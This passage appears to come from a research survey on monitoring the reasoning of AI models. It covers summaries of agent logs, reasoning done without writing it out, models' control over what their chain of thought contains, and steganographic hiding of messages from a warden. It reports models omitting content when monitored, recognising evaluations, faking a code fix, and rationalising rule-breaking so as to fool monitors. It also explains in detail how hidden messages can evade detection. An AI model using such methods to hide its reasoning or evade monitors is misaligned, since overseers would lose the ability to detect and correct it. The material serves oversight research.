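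A summary may also be empty. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), OpenAI models returned an empty summary in 7% to 50% of calls, depending on the instructions, even though the researchers paid for thousands of reasoning tokens in those calls. A monitor should not treat an empty summary as a sign that the model did little reasoning.

These omissions matter because the untidy parts of reasoning can be evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that summarizing may remove hedging, changes of direction and self-corrections that a monitor needs to judge a model's confidence. Its experiments did not cover summaries, so this claim is untested there. For the invoice agent, the most revealing sentence might be a passing remark that a proper fix would take too long, which a summarizer asked for the main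 points could reasonably drop.

Even a careful summarizer will find it difficult to choose which reasoning steps to keep. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step influenced a model's answer and tested whether the influential steps could be identified from their text. They could be identified reasonably well when the answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right. A summary of a successful run could therefore read well and still omit the steps that produced the result.

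Summaries may reassure human reviewers without helping them. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people logic problems along with an AI model's answers. Adding summaries of the model's reasoning increased trust, but people who saw the summaries solved the problems no better than people who saw only the answers.

Few studies compare a monitor that reads a summary with one that reads the original reasoning from the same run. METR's results are only indirect evidence. Access to reasoning helped monitors much less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which METR had summaries of the reasoning, than with GPT-5, for which it had the full reasoning. The summaries may have left out useful evidence, but monitors also caught Claude very often without any reasoning, which left less room for improvement. Yeadon and colleagues cite a closer comparison by Algaba and colleagues,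 who used summaries and full reasoning to predict whether answers were correct. How much each helped depended heavily on the strength of the model reading it and whether that model also saw the prompt.

### Summaries of long records

Reviewers also shorten agents' logs because the originals can be very long. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) reports that 3,973 records of programming agents averaged 35,664 lines each. The tool turns each record into a diagram with about 35 points, each linked to the original text so a reviewer can look up the details.

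More researchers have tested shortened logs than summaries of reasoning, and some found that shortening helped. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) reports that summarizing records in stages improved monitoring, especially with stronger monitor models. *Hodoscope* (2026) found that short descriptions of each action's purpose helped reviewers discover misbehavior. The descriptions leave out details such as the name of the software project, so similar behavior from different projects appears together.

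*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the most direct comparisons between checking a summary and checking the full record. A language model read each agent's record once and wrote a *ledger*, a factual account of what the agent did. Another copy of the model then checked the ledger against rules that the first copy had never seen. The researchers compared the checker's AUC with that of the same model reading the full record, and with that of a version that received both the ledger and a complete log of the agent's actions.

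| What the monitor checked | Ledger | Full record | Ledger and action log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, single forbidden actions | 0.889 | 0.884 | 0.886 |
| Office tasks, rules that combine several facts | 0.777 | 0.703 | 0.691 |
| Customer service, single forbidden actions | 0.938 | 0.830 | 0.911 |
| Customer service, the same rules without tool names | 0.920 | 0.769 | 0.789 |
| Computer use, sabotage | 0.770 | 0.896 | 0.878 |

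The ledger was significantly better than the full record on four of eight sets of rules and about as good on the other four. These eight sets did not include the sabotage test. Most of the gain for rules that combine several facts came from one rule, which forbade emailing anyone the user had not mentioned.

A ledger adds no evidence, so the improvement must come from making the existing evidence easier to use, which reduces the part of the shortfall that Xu calls utilization. When the full-record monitor first listed the relevant actions, its accuracy no longer differed significantly from the ledger monitor's, which also supports this explanation.

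Ledgers also cost less when an organization checks the same records repeatedly. For office tasks, writing a ledger took about 32,000 tokens and each check about 2,100, compared with 30,000 to reread the record. The total for k checks is

ledger: 32,000 + 2,100 × k  
full record: 30,000 × k

The ledger therefore takes more tokens for one check but fewer from the second onward. For eight checks, it takes about a fifth as many.

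How the writer organizes the ledger affects which details it keeps. In one case, a ledger with fixed sections reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost an amount that a spending rule depended on, while a free-form ledger kept it. Across 611 actions, the free-form ledgers recorded the action together with its recipient, amount or file 71% of the time, compared with 30% for the ledgers with fixed sections.

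The ledgers did worse than full records when the evidence was in long file contents or program output, as in the computer-use test. They also did worse on rules about what a message said, such as a ban on sharing private information. In customer-service runs where both the user and the agent could act, some ledgers didn't record who had done what, which caused false alarms. A larger model reading the full record was also better at adding up amounts and counting orders.

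Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original records, because a fact missing from the ledger will be missing from every later check. They did not test agents that try to make the ledger's writer overlook something.

### When more material makes a monitor worse

Adding the action log lowered the ledger monitor's score by 0.086 on office-task rules that combine several facts and by 0.131 on customer-service rules without tool names. The extra text seems to have distracted the monitor. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) gives a similar problem as one reason its monitor of computer-using agents reads a running summary of past actions instead of the old screenshots. Current models often have trouble interpreting long sequences of screenshots, which also take a lot of compute to process.

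Seeing a model's reasoning can also lead a monitor to accept an answer it would otherwise reject. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) studied models that learned during training to justify breaking a set of written principles. In some cases, a monitor correctly flagged a violation when it saw only the principles and the final answer, but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. These cases became more common as training continued, although a larger monitor was rarely fooled.

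The same concern led Anthropic to hide the agent's prose from Claude Code's monitor. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) also used actions alone for its main tests, because reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what the agent is doing. But its monitors did better when they could also see the reasoning if agents openly mentioned a hidden task that had left no evidence in their tool calls.

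Other comparisons suggest that reading the reasoning rarely makes monitors worse. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, removing it usually made them moderately worse and only rarely better. Shiromani and Richter offer an explanation for cases where removing it helps. If the actions already reveal most of the misbehavior in a test, the reasoning adds little for most runs and may look like noise in the average, even though it is essential for the rest.

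Developers can show a monitor only part of the record and still keep the full record, which investigators may need later. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that AI agents that pursued unauthorized goals in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and logs. Rein argues that companies should protect the systems that record and display this evidence as critical security infrastructure, because monitoring fails if an agent can tamper with them.

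## How much of a model's thinking never reaches its written reasoning?

A language model asked to multiply 17 by 24 can print 408 without showing any working, because the network does the multiplication internally. The same thing can happen within a chain of thought, when a model works out an intermediate step internally and writes down only what follows from it. Even a monitor that saw the model's full output would miss that step.

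Even a long chain of thought records only a little of the computation behind it. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token it writes can convey at most about 17 bits of information, while its internal state consists of thousands of numbers. Much of that state may be irrelevant to a monitor, but the safety question is whether a model could work out something harmful there without writing about it.

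### Why hard problems push reasoning into text

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues gave two reasons to expect useful evidence in a chain of thought. The first is *necessity*, meaning that some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing out intermediate steps. The second is *propensity*, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Necessity offers more security, because a model can more easily stop writing out steps it doesn't need than steps it does.

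The argument that a model must write out some of its reasoning rests on the *Transformer*, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer produces one token at a time, and the computation for each token passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but nothing passes from a higher layer back down to a lower one. To continue working from a result at the top of the stack, the model has to write it as a token and read that token back in.

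This limits how many steps can depend on one another. If a model has L layers and writes n tokens of reasoning before its answer begins, the longest possible chain of dependent steps is roughly

without written reasoning: L  
with written reasoning: (n + 1) × L

A model with 100 layers can take 100 sequential steps without written reasoning, and about 100,000 if it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A long prompt does not raise the limit of 100, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel through the same 100 layers.

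Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory. They propose that a Transformer must use it for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what it contains. The architecture supports only the first claim. The second depends on models' tendency to use words the way people do, which they learn from human text.

The usual method of training reasoning models also helps. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer rewards a model for good results, which makes the behavior that led to them more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look acceptable. Researchers have found models writing things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

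### Where the argument stops holding

A model may have to write out its reasoning to do a hard task, but that doesn't help a monitor when the harmful act is easy. The programming agent that faked a fix for invoice rounding only had to add one line that returned the expected total, and a capable model could do that without writing down any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially those that take planning and have to avoid detection, but they expect exceptions as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work.

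A hard task doesn't guarantee incriminating written reasoning either. The argument implies only that some of the reasoning the model relies on will appear in the text. An agent might write pages of technical steps that would equally suit an honest purpose and never mention its actual one.

Changes in training could weaken both necessity and propensity. If rewards depend only on results, the reasoning may drift away from readable English. If developers grade the reasoning, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, the model may learn to write text that scores well but reflects its decisions less accurately. Even grading only the answer could affect the reasoning somewhat, because largely the same network writes both.

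OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the chains of thought of several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims to avoid such grading because it expects that too much would make models' reasoning less informative.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure these properties and publish the results. Researchers now track two of them as warning signs: how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any steps, and how well it can control the content of its reasoning when told to.

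### Solving problems without written steps

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures unwritten reasoning by comparing models with people. The researchers have a model answer questions from 43 benchmarks without a chain of thought, then estimate its *50% time horizon*, the time a person typically needs for a task that the model gets right half the time. A model with a five-minute horizon may itself answer in a second or two.

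The UK AI Security Institute found a large jump on this measure in 2026. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written work that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier solved problems that would take about six minutes.

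Other estimates for the same model are similar. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong essay on OpenAI's safety documents, reports the institute's provisional figure from September. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a test suite that covers mathematics and other subjects.

| Estimate for GPT-6 Astra | Material | Difficulty in human time |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, September 2026 | Mathematics | 30 minutes |
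| AI Security Institute, December 2026 | Mathematics | 40 minutes |
| *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* | Several kinds of task | Probably 15 to 40 minutes, possibly 8 minutes to an hour |

The institute warned in September that its estimate might be too high, because some of the test problems could have been in the model's training data. The institute also had little time for the work. The broader suite makes it less likely that the whole jump came from familiar mathematics problems, but Astra scored close to the maximum on that suite, so its upper limit is hard to estimate.

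Progress was also much faster than that suite's builders had forecast. Using results from 2019 to April 2026, they predicted that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

A network can take only a limited number of sequential steps before it answers, but a problem that takes a person 40 minutes may still fit within that limit. The time a person spends doesn't show how many steps have to happen in order. A student may try ten approaches one after another, while a network can work on several at once in the same layer. The network may also remember a result that the student has to derive.

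Astra scored much higher on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as looking up an item that points to a second item, which points to a third. Parallel work and memory may not fully explain these scores, which suggest that the model can fit more dependent steps into its unwritten computation or make better use of the steps available.

Redwood Research notes that if models can reason at length without text, developers could not easily understand their motives or catch dangerous plans. Such models might also drift further from human patterns of thought, because they would no longer have to express their reasoning in language learned from people. Mathematics problems are an imperfect guide to how well models can plan without text. A mathematics problem includes everything needed to solve it, whereas an agent planning to sabotage a company's software has to open files and run programs to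 learn how the software works, which leaves a record.

### Keeping content out of the reasoning

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, examined the other warning sign. An ideal test would use a model that had developed harmful goals by itself and check whether it could keep them out of its reasoning. OpenAI measured something simpler, which is whether models can follow a user's instructions about how to write their reasoning. It calls this ability *CoT controllability*:

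controllability = chains of thought that follow the instruction ÷ all chains of thought tested

The test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks. Each one adds an instruction about the chain of thought to a problem from an established benchmark in science, general knowledge, tool use or programming. A model might have to write its reasoning in lowercase, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or add a given word to the end of every sentence. Following the instruction only in the final answer doesn't count.

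OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and the leading ones scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models generally understood the instruction. Many remarked partway through their reasoning that they were breaking it, then continued to break it.

Several conditions changed the scores:

- In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control, although the gain tapered off at larger sizes.
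- Models lost control as they reasoned for longer.
- A small open model, OLMo-3-7B, lost more than nine-tenths of its control over the course of reinforcement learning on mathematics.
- Telling models that someone was monitoring or evaluating them raised control slightly.
- An automated search found prompts that raised control on the instructions it had practiced on, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

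OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. It acknowledged that CoT-Control covers a narrow set of instructions and could overestimate or underestimate a model's control. OpenAI also did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low. It therefore proposed the test as an early warning and promised to publish results for new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

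The effect of length has a simple possible explanation. Suppose a model has to avoid a word and slips with probability q in each sentence, independently. Its chance of getting through n sentences without a slip is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, the model has about a 37% chance of revealing nothing in 100 sentences and a 0.004% chance in 1,000. To have an even chance over 1,000 sentences, it would need to reveal something in fewer than one sentence in 1,400. Longer reasoning therefore helps a monitor that needs only one revealing sentence.

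Six months later, control had risen sharply. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes results from the GPT-6 Astra system card for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Because the lengths are similar, the rise doesn't simply reflect shorter reasoning. According to the essay, the practical difference may be even larger, because Astra also writes less for the same task.

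If Astra had the same 60.9% chance of success in every stretch of 1,000 tokens, it would succeed over 3,000 tokens about 23% of the time and over 10,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, since a model's failure rate may not stay constant, but it fits the AI Security Institute's findings. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content, but sustaining this was still difficult over tens of thousands of words of reasoning.

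### What OpenAI found about the causes

OpenAI's November 2026 paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* returns to both warning signs. It studies four parts of a model's development and finds that each can affect one of the two signs.

| Part of development | Effect |
|---|---|
| *Pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text | Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning |
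| Architecture, the design of the network | Some changes improve reasoning without written steps |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Training on text that models wrote | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

The measure of prediction was *perplexity*. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i in a text of N tokens,

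perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × the sum of ln pᵢ]

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining is largely meant to lower perplexity. A link between lower perplexity and unwritten reasoning is therefore a safety problem, because developers could not easily avoid the unwritten reasoning without giving up some of the improvement they want.

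The researchers call both warning signs imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

The result for reinforcement learning is compatible with the March study, even though such training greatly reduced control there. The March result came from one small model whose reinforcement learning covered only mathematics, and the November study reports only that reinforcement learning can raise control. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra's control increased during training. The type of training probably matters, so a result from one small model was a poor basis for expecting control to stay low.

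A model can also gain the ability to leave things out of its reasoning and not use it, so control over reasoning is not the same as monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability* found in 2025 that reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not materially reduce what monitors could learn from reasoning.

### Networks that loop instead of writing

Some architectures let a model reason for longer before it has to put any of that reasoning into text. In a design with *recurrent depth*, the network runs some of its layers several times before it produces the next token. Suppose a 100-layer model runs 20 of its layers five times and the rest once. Each token then gets 80 + (5 × 20) = 180 steps instead of 100, and the extra 80 steps produce no text.

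More radical designs feed the network's internal numbers back in as input instead of a written token, so the number of dependent steps can grow without any text. Korbak and colleagues warned that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words, and suggested that a developer who releases one should explain the decision in its safety document.

In September 2026, news reports said that GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model uses a small amount of it, and OpenAI considers the effect on monitorability minimal so far. Korbak, by then an OpenAI researcher, attributed the decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to changes in architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

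The essay argues that greater capability does not fully explain Astra's horizon without written steps, which the institute estimates at 30 minutes. By the essay's reckoning, Astra's general ability would suggest only five to nine minutes. It offers as possible causes reinforcement learning, which was found in March to lower control, and pretraining data, which may now include many accounts of how AI companies monitor reasoning.

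OpenAI's November study weakens the argument from the March finding, since it shows that reinforcement learning can raise control as well. But it also confirms that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, so recurrent depth is a plausible contributor. How much it contributes is uncertain, because a new release usually differs from the last in data, size, architecture and training at once, and comparing the two can't separate the effects. Measuring the effect of recurrent depth would require versions of the same model trained with and without it.

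Developers could agree to limit recurrent depth if it caused most of the decline. But if greater intelligence is the cause, the decline will continue in every capable model, whatever its design.

### From ability to behavior

The AI Security Institute had warned in May 2026 that such a decline was likely. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) drew on interviews with experts to describe how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that some of the properties that oversight depends on were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. In a separate test, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past monitors that saw only their actions, though this comparison left out attempts that the models refused.

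One objection is that these findings demonstrate abilities, and a model that omits something when told to might not choose to do so on its own. The institute limits its finding about omission to cases where a model received explicit instructions, and doesn't estimate how often models omit information in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly reports that Astra's worrying results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

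That reassurance is weaker than it looks, because some of the evidence for Astra's good behavior comes from reading its chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that a less informative chain of thought would make a model appear better behaved even if nothing else had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider it alongside the limits of monitoring. The objection applies less to tests that score what a model did, regardless of what it wrote.

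Some evidence suggests that models also leave information out of their reasoning without being told to. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less once they learned that a monitor was present. Writing less has the same effect on a monitor as concealment, though it doesn't prove that the agents were hiding anything. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, the modified model also left side tasks out of its reasoning, although nobody had asked it to.

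Models that recognize tests complicate all of these comparisons. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Models may behave differently under those conditions than in ordinary use, in either direction.

Models' difficulty controlling long chains of thought is a better reason for confidence, because it limits even deliberate concealment. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But this protection weakens as models solve harder problems without written reasoning, because fewer harmful tasks then require long chains of thought.

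The inference also assumes that reasoning which helps with a harmful task will look harmful. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares the chain of thought to the notebook of someone plotting a revolution who knows that the secret police will read it. The plotter can't write down the plan but can list train times, which are useful and look innocent. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2025. How much innocent-looking reasoning helps a model depends on the task, and a monitor that also sees the model's actions may be able to work out what the reasoning was for.

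Direct tests of monitoring also show a decline. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. A full-context monitor reads the prompt, the chain of thought, the actions and the output, so the decline affects even monitors with a broad view. On some tests, however, monitors still caught nearly everything. Korbak said that the combined monitors OpenAI uses in practice still worked reliably, but was "deeply worried" by the trend and saw no good substitute for reading the reasoning.

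Other developers report similar changes. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网科技. The institute still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

Extra training might reverse a decline in how much of a model's thinking appears in its written reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. The reward uses mutual information and needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in all three experimental models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through compression, one through learning to evade a monitor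 and one through training on synthetic documents. It rewards a model for writing more of what determines its answer, but it can't make the model need the text to reach that answer. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning could still do so in cases the training didn't cover.

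## What does it take to hide a message in ordinary text?

Suppose an AI agent writes a daily project update for another company's agent, and a monitor reads every word. The updates are accurate and mention nothing confidential. But the two agents have privately agreed to encode a confidential price in certain choices between equally natural wordings.

The monitor has the full output here, but it effectively sees only part of it, because it checks only the ordinary meaning and the price is hidden in choices that leave that meaning unchanged. If the updates look statistically the same with and without the hidden price, even a perfect monitor that lacks the private understanding can only guess whether a price is there.

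### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, described the standard version of this situation in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape but can communicate only through messages that the warden reads. If the warden finds a code or cipher, both prisoners go into solitary confinement. Alice is the sender, Bob is the receiver and the warden is the monitor. Encryption alone would hide the content of their messages, but the visibly scrambled text would give them away. They need steganography, which hides the existence of a secret message.

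In the original problem, the prisoners are allowed to add check bits that prove a message is genuine. Simmons, in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that they can use some of these bits for a hidden message without changing the readable one. This weakens the protection against forgery. If they use 10 of 30 check bits, for example, a forger's chance of guessing correctly rises from about one in a billion to one in a million. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden message can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind it.

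### When hiding counts as secure

The cryptographer Christian Cachin defined security by comparing two distributions. Let P₀ be the distribution of innocent texts and P₁ the distribution of texts with hidden messages. In the notation of Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, a system is ε-secure if

D(P₁ ‖ P₀) = the sum over all texts v of P₁(v) × ln[P₁(v) / P₀(v)] ≤ ε

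D is the *relative entropy*. It measures how much evidence a text with a hidden message provides, on average, that it contains one. If D is 0, the two distributions are identical and no statistical test can tell them apart.

A small bias in wording can be hard to detect in one sentence but reveal the sender over a long correspondence. Suppose innocent writers use two wordings equally often, while a sender hiding messages uses the first 60% of the time. For one choice, the relative entropy is about 0.02, and a warden can tell the sender from an innocent writer with a balanced accuracy of at most 55%. Over 100 independent choices, the relative entropy adds up to about 2, and a warden who counts the wordings can reach 84%.

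Cachin's definition puts no limit on the warden's computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, required only that no warden with realistic computing power can detect the hidden messages. But their warden knows the hiding method, the distribution of innocent texts and everything the prisoners have sent so far, though not their secret key. The warden even chooses which messages to hide, then receives either texts that contain them or innocent texts and has to tell which.

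Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganography is possible if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Cryptographers widely believe they exist, and ordinary encryption relies on the same assumption. In the 2009 journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford proved that secure steganography requires both one-way functions and the ability to draw samples of innocent messages.

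In the proof, the sender draws innocent messages, ones it could have sent anyway, until one happens to match the hidden content under the secret key. To anyone without the key, the chosen message looks like an ordinary draw.

Hiding a message takes more work as the message gets longer. Fitting b bits into one block of text takes about 2ᵇ draws, which is roughly 1,000 for 10 bits and a million for 20. Hopper and colleagues proved that a method designed to work with any kind of innocent message can't do much better, so a sender has to split a long message across many blocks.

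The guarantee also requires a perfect source of samples, meaning that the sender can return to the same point in a conversation and draw a fresh, independent message each time. A person can't reliably do this, because the first attempt at a letter influences the second. A computer program can do it easily by running a language model again from the same point. Anwar and colleagues note that generative models have made even perfectly secure steganography practical.

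That result applies to software that uses a language model as a source of text. A model that hid messages by itself would have to work out the encoding internally while also writing sensible prose, and the theorems don't show whether any existing model can do both.

### How much a text can hold

A message can be hidden only where the sender has a choice. If a text has 100 places with two equally natural wordings each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ versions of it, so it has room for at most

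log₂(2¹⁰⁰) = 100 bits

That is enough for about 21 random letters. With three equally natural wordings at each place, the limit would be 158 bits. A reply that has to be exactly "yes" can't hide anything in its wording.

The limit is lower if one wording is more common than the other, because the sender has to preserve the usual proportions. If innocent writers choose the first wording 90% of the time, each place can carry at most 0.47 bits on average, or 47 bits for the whole text.

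Systems whose hidden messages all have the same length face a stricter limit. An innocent writer would choose the common wording in all 100 places about once in 38,000 texts. There are 65,536 possible 16-bit messages, and the receiver can decode any given text as only one of them. If all the messages are equally likely, the text with the common wording throughout will appear at most once in 65,536 texts. A warden with enough samples could notice that this is too rare, so the limit in this case is about 15 bits. Hopper and colleagues proved a general version of this limit.

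Choices in real text also depend on one another. A writer who spells "colour" the British way will usually spell "favour" that way too, so 100 such words may offer one free choice instead of 100. Counting synonyms therefore overstates how much hidden information a text can hold.

A warden who alters messages further reduces how much a sender can hide. Hopper and colleagues recount that during the Second World War, postal censors sometimes deleted harmless-looking sentences at random in case they concealed something. For a hidden message to survive such changes, the sender has to repeat parts of it, which leaves less room for the rest. Having another model paraphrase a text applies the same idea to AI systems.

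A low capacity gives little protection if the secret is short. One bit is enough to tell another agent whether to accept an offer, and a password may need fewer than 100 bits.

### What the two sides have to share

The constructions in *Provably Secure Steganography* require Alice and Bob to agree on a method and a secret key before they start. If they shared no secret, the warden could run Bob's decoding procedure too. Alice and Bob also both need to know what Alice has sent so far, because that history determines which messages would seem ordinary next.

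Two people can exchange hidden messages without sharing a secret in advance. In ordinary public-key encryption, the receiver publishes one key for writing messages and keeps another for reading them. Von Ahn and Hopper, in *Public-Key Steganography*, adapted this idea to hide messages between people who have never met. Their method is guaranteed to hide messages only from wardens with limited computing power, since hiding without a shared secret is impossible against a warden with unlimited computing power. Both sides still have to know which method to use.

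Two AI models that have not coordinated beforehand would have difficulty hiding messages in a supervised conversation. They share no private key, and they can't openly propose a code without alerting the monitor. Each would have to guess which code the other would be likely to use, and a capable monitor could make the same guess. Copies of one model share habits that might make guessing easier, but a company can use another copy, with the same habits, as the monitor.

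Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that some pairs of models developed shared private meanings through repeated interaction and feedback, even though they were not given a code.

A model's chain of thought is a special case because the same model writes and reads it, so the model doesn't have to coordinate with a separate receiver. It must still be able to decode what it encoded, and training a model only to encode or only to decode doesn't guarantee that it can do both.

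### Why reasoning has no innocent standard

Cachin's definition and the one in *Provably Secure Steganography* both compare a suspicious text with innocent ones. A warden can estimate what innocent texts look like for some kinds of message. An email provider, for instance, has a lot of ordinary email to study.

Anwar and colleagues point out that the comparison is circular for a model's reasoning, since a researcher collecting a sample of innocent reasoning would already have to know which reasoning contains hidden messages. Reasoning from a different model is a poor substitute because what is normal varies with the model and its training. For example, OpenAI's o3 has written passages with strange word choices that could be a harmless by-product of training or an attempt at encoding.

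Asking another language model whether the text looks suspicious has the same weakness. The model may flag odd but innocent text and miss well-hidden messages, which are designed to look normal. If text with hidden messages has exactly the same distribution as innocent text (P₁ = P₀), even a complete description of innocent text would not help the model tell them apart.

### Comparing two readers

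Anwar and colleagues look at what a text enables its readers to do. Alice and Bob exchange messages because they want to escape, so Bob's behavior may reveal a message that the warden can't find in the letters. Similarly, a chain of thought with a hidden hint should help a model that can decode the hint more than it helps a similar model that can't. The researchers call the second model the *sentinel*.

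The auditor chooses a task with known answers, such as passing a set of software tests, and a way to score it. For each reader, the auditor compares the best score the reader can achieve with the text to the best it can achieve without the text:

usable information = best score with the text − best score without it

The *steganographic gap* is the difference between the two readers, and the normalized gap expresses it as a share of the receiver's gain:

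gap = I_rec − I_sen  
normalized gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

Here I_rec and I_sen are the usable information for the receiver and the sentinel. Suppose both models pass 50% of the software tests without the text. With it, the receiver passes 90% and the sentinel 60%. The receiver gains 40 percentage points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 30 points. The normalized gap is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75, so three-quarters of the text's usefulness to the receiver is unavailable to the sentinel.

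Usable information can violate the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing data cannot add information. Translating a French text into English adds no information in the usual sense, but it makes the text much more useful to a reader who knows only English. Usable information is meant to capture such differences, because the reader's limited ability to decode a message keeps it hidden.

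The classical definition is a special case. Suppose the task is to say whether a text contains a hidden message, half of the texts do, and the receiver always knows. Without the text, both readers score 50%. With it, the receiver scores 100%, while the best possible sentinel scores ½ + ½ × TV, where TV is the total variation distance between innocent texts and texts with hidden messages. Therefore

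normalized gap = 1 − (½ × TV) / ½ = 1 − TV

The gap is 1 when hiding is perfect and 0 when the sentinel can always detect it.

### Does the measure behave as it should?

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on cases where they controlled how much was hidden, because they considered current models too weak at steganography to provide good examples. In the first test, a Qwen model wrote reasoning for mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and a puzzle about coin flips. The receiver got the reasoning in plain English, and the sentinel, an identical model, got a version with some words in a simple cipher. As the share of words in cipher rose from none to all, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1.

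Next, the researchers trained models to solve the coin puzzle using codewords for heads and tails. One model learned four codewords, another learned two of those four, and a third learned none.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Knows four codewords | Knows none | 0.92 |
| Knows two codewords | Knows none | 0.70 |
| Knows four codewords | Knows two of them | 0.29 |
| Knows none | Knows none | 0.01 |

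The second and third rows both involve two codewords that the sentinel doesn't know, but the gaps are very different. A sentinel that knows half the code can probably work out much of the rest from context. When a sentinel had more time to think, the gap also narrowed, and the sentinel more often stated the codewords' meaning in its reasoning.

In a third test, a version of GPT-4.1 learned to write enciphered reasoning that contained a secret, and the task was to recover the secret. The gap grew with training. It was smaller when the sentinel was based on GPT-4.1 than when it was based on GPT-5, so similarity to the sender may matter more than general ability. The researchers suggest another possible explanation, that GPT-5's stricter safeguards limited its performance.

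A final test checked whether the measure would stay at zero when a model used a code that anyone could read. The researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications and then predict the decision from its summary alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted. The summaries could not mention nationality, so the model learned to describe English applicants negatively and Welsh ones positively. An untrained copy of the model predicted the decisions from these summaries just as accurately, at about 88%, so there was no positive gap between the two.

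The loan result is correct under the definition, but it shows why a gap of zero does not rule out a problem. The summaries conveyed a discriminatory decision without mentioning nationality, which the rules prohibited. A monitor that searched only for forbidden words would have approved them, even though a reader who paid attention to tone could predict the outcome.

### What the gap can miss

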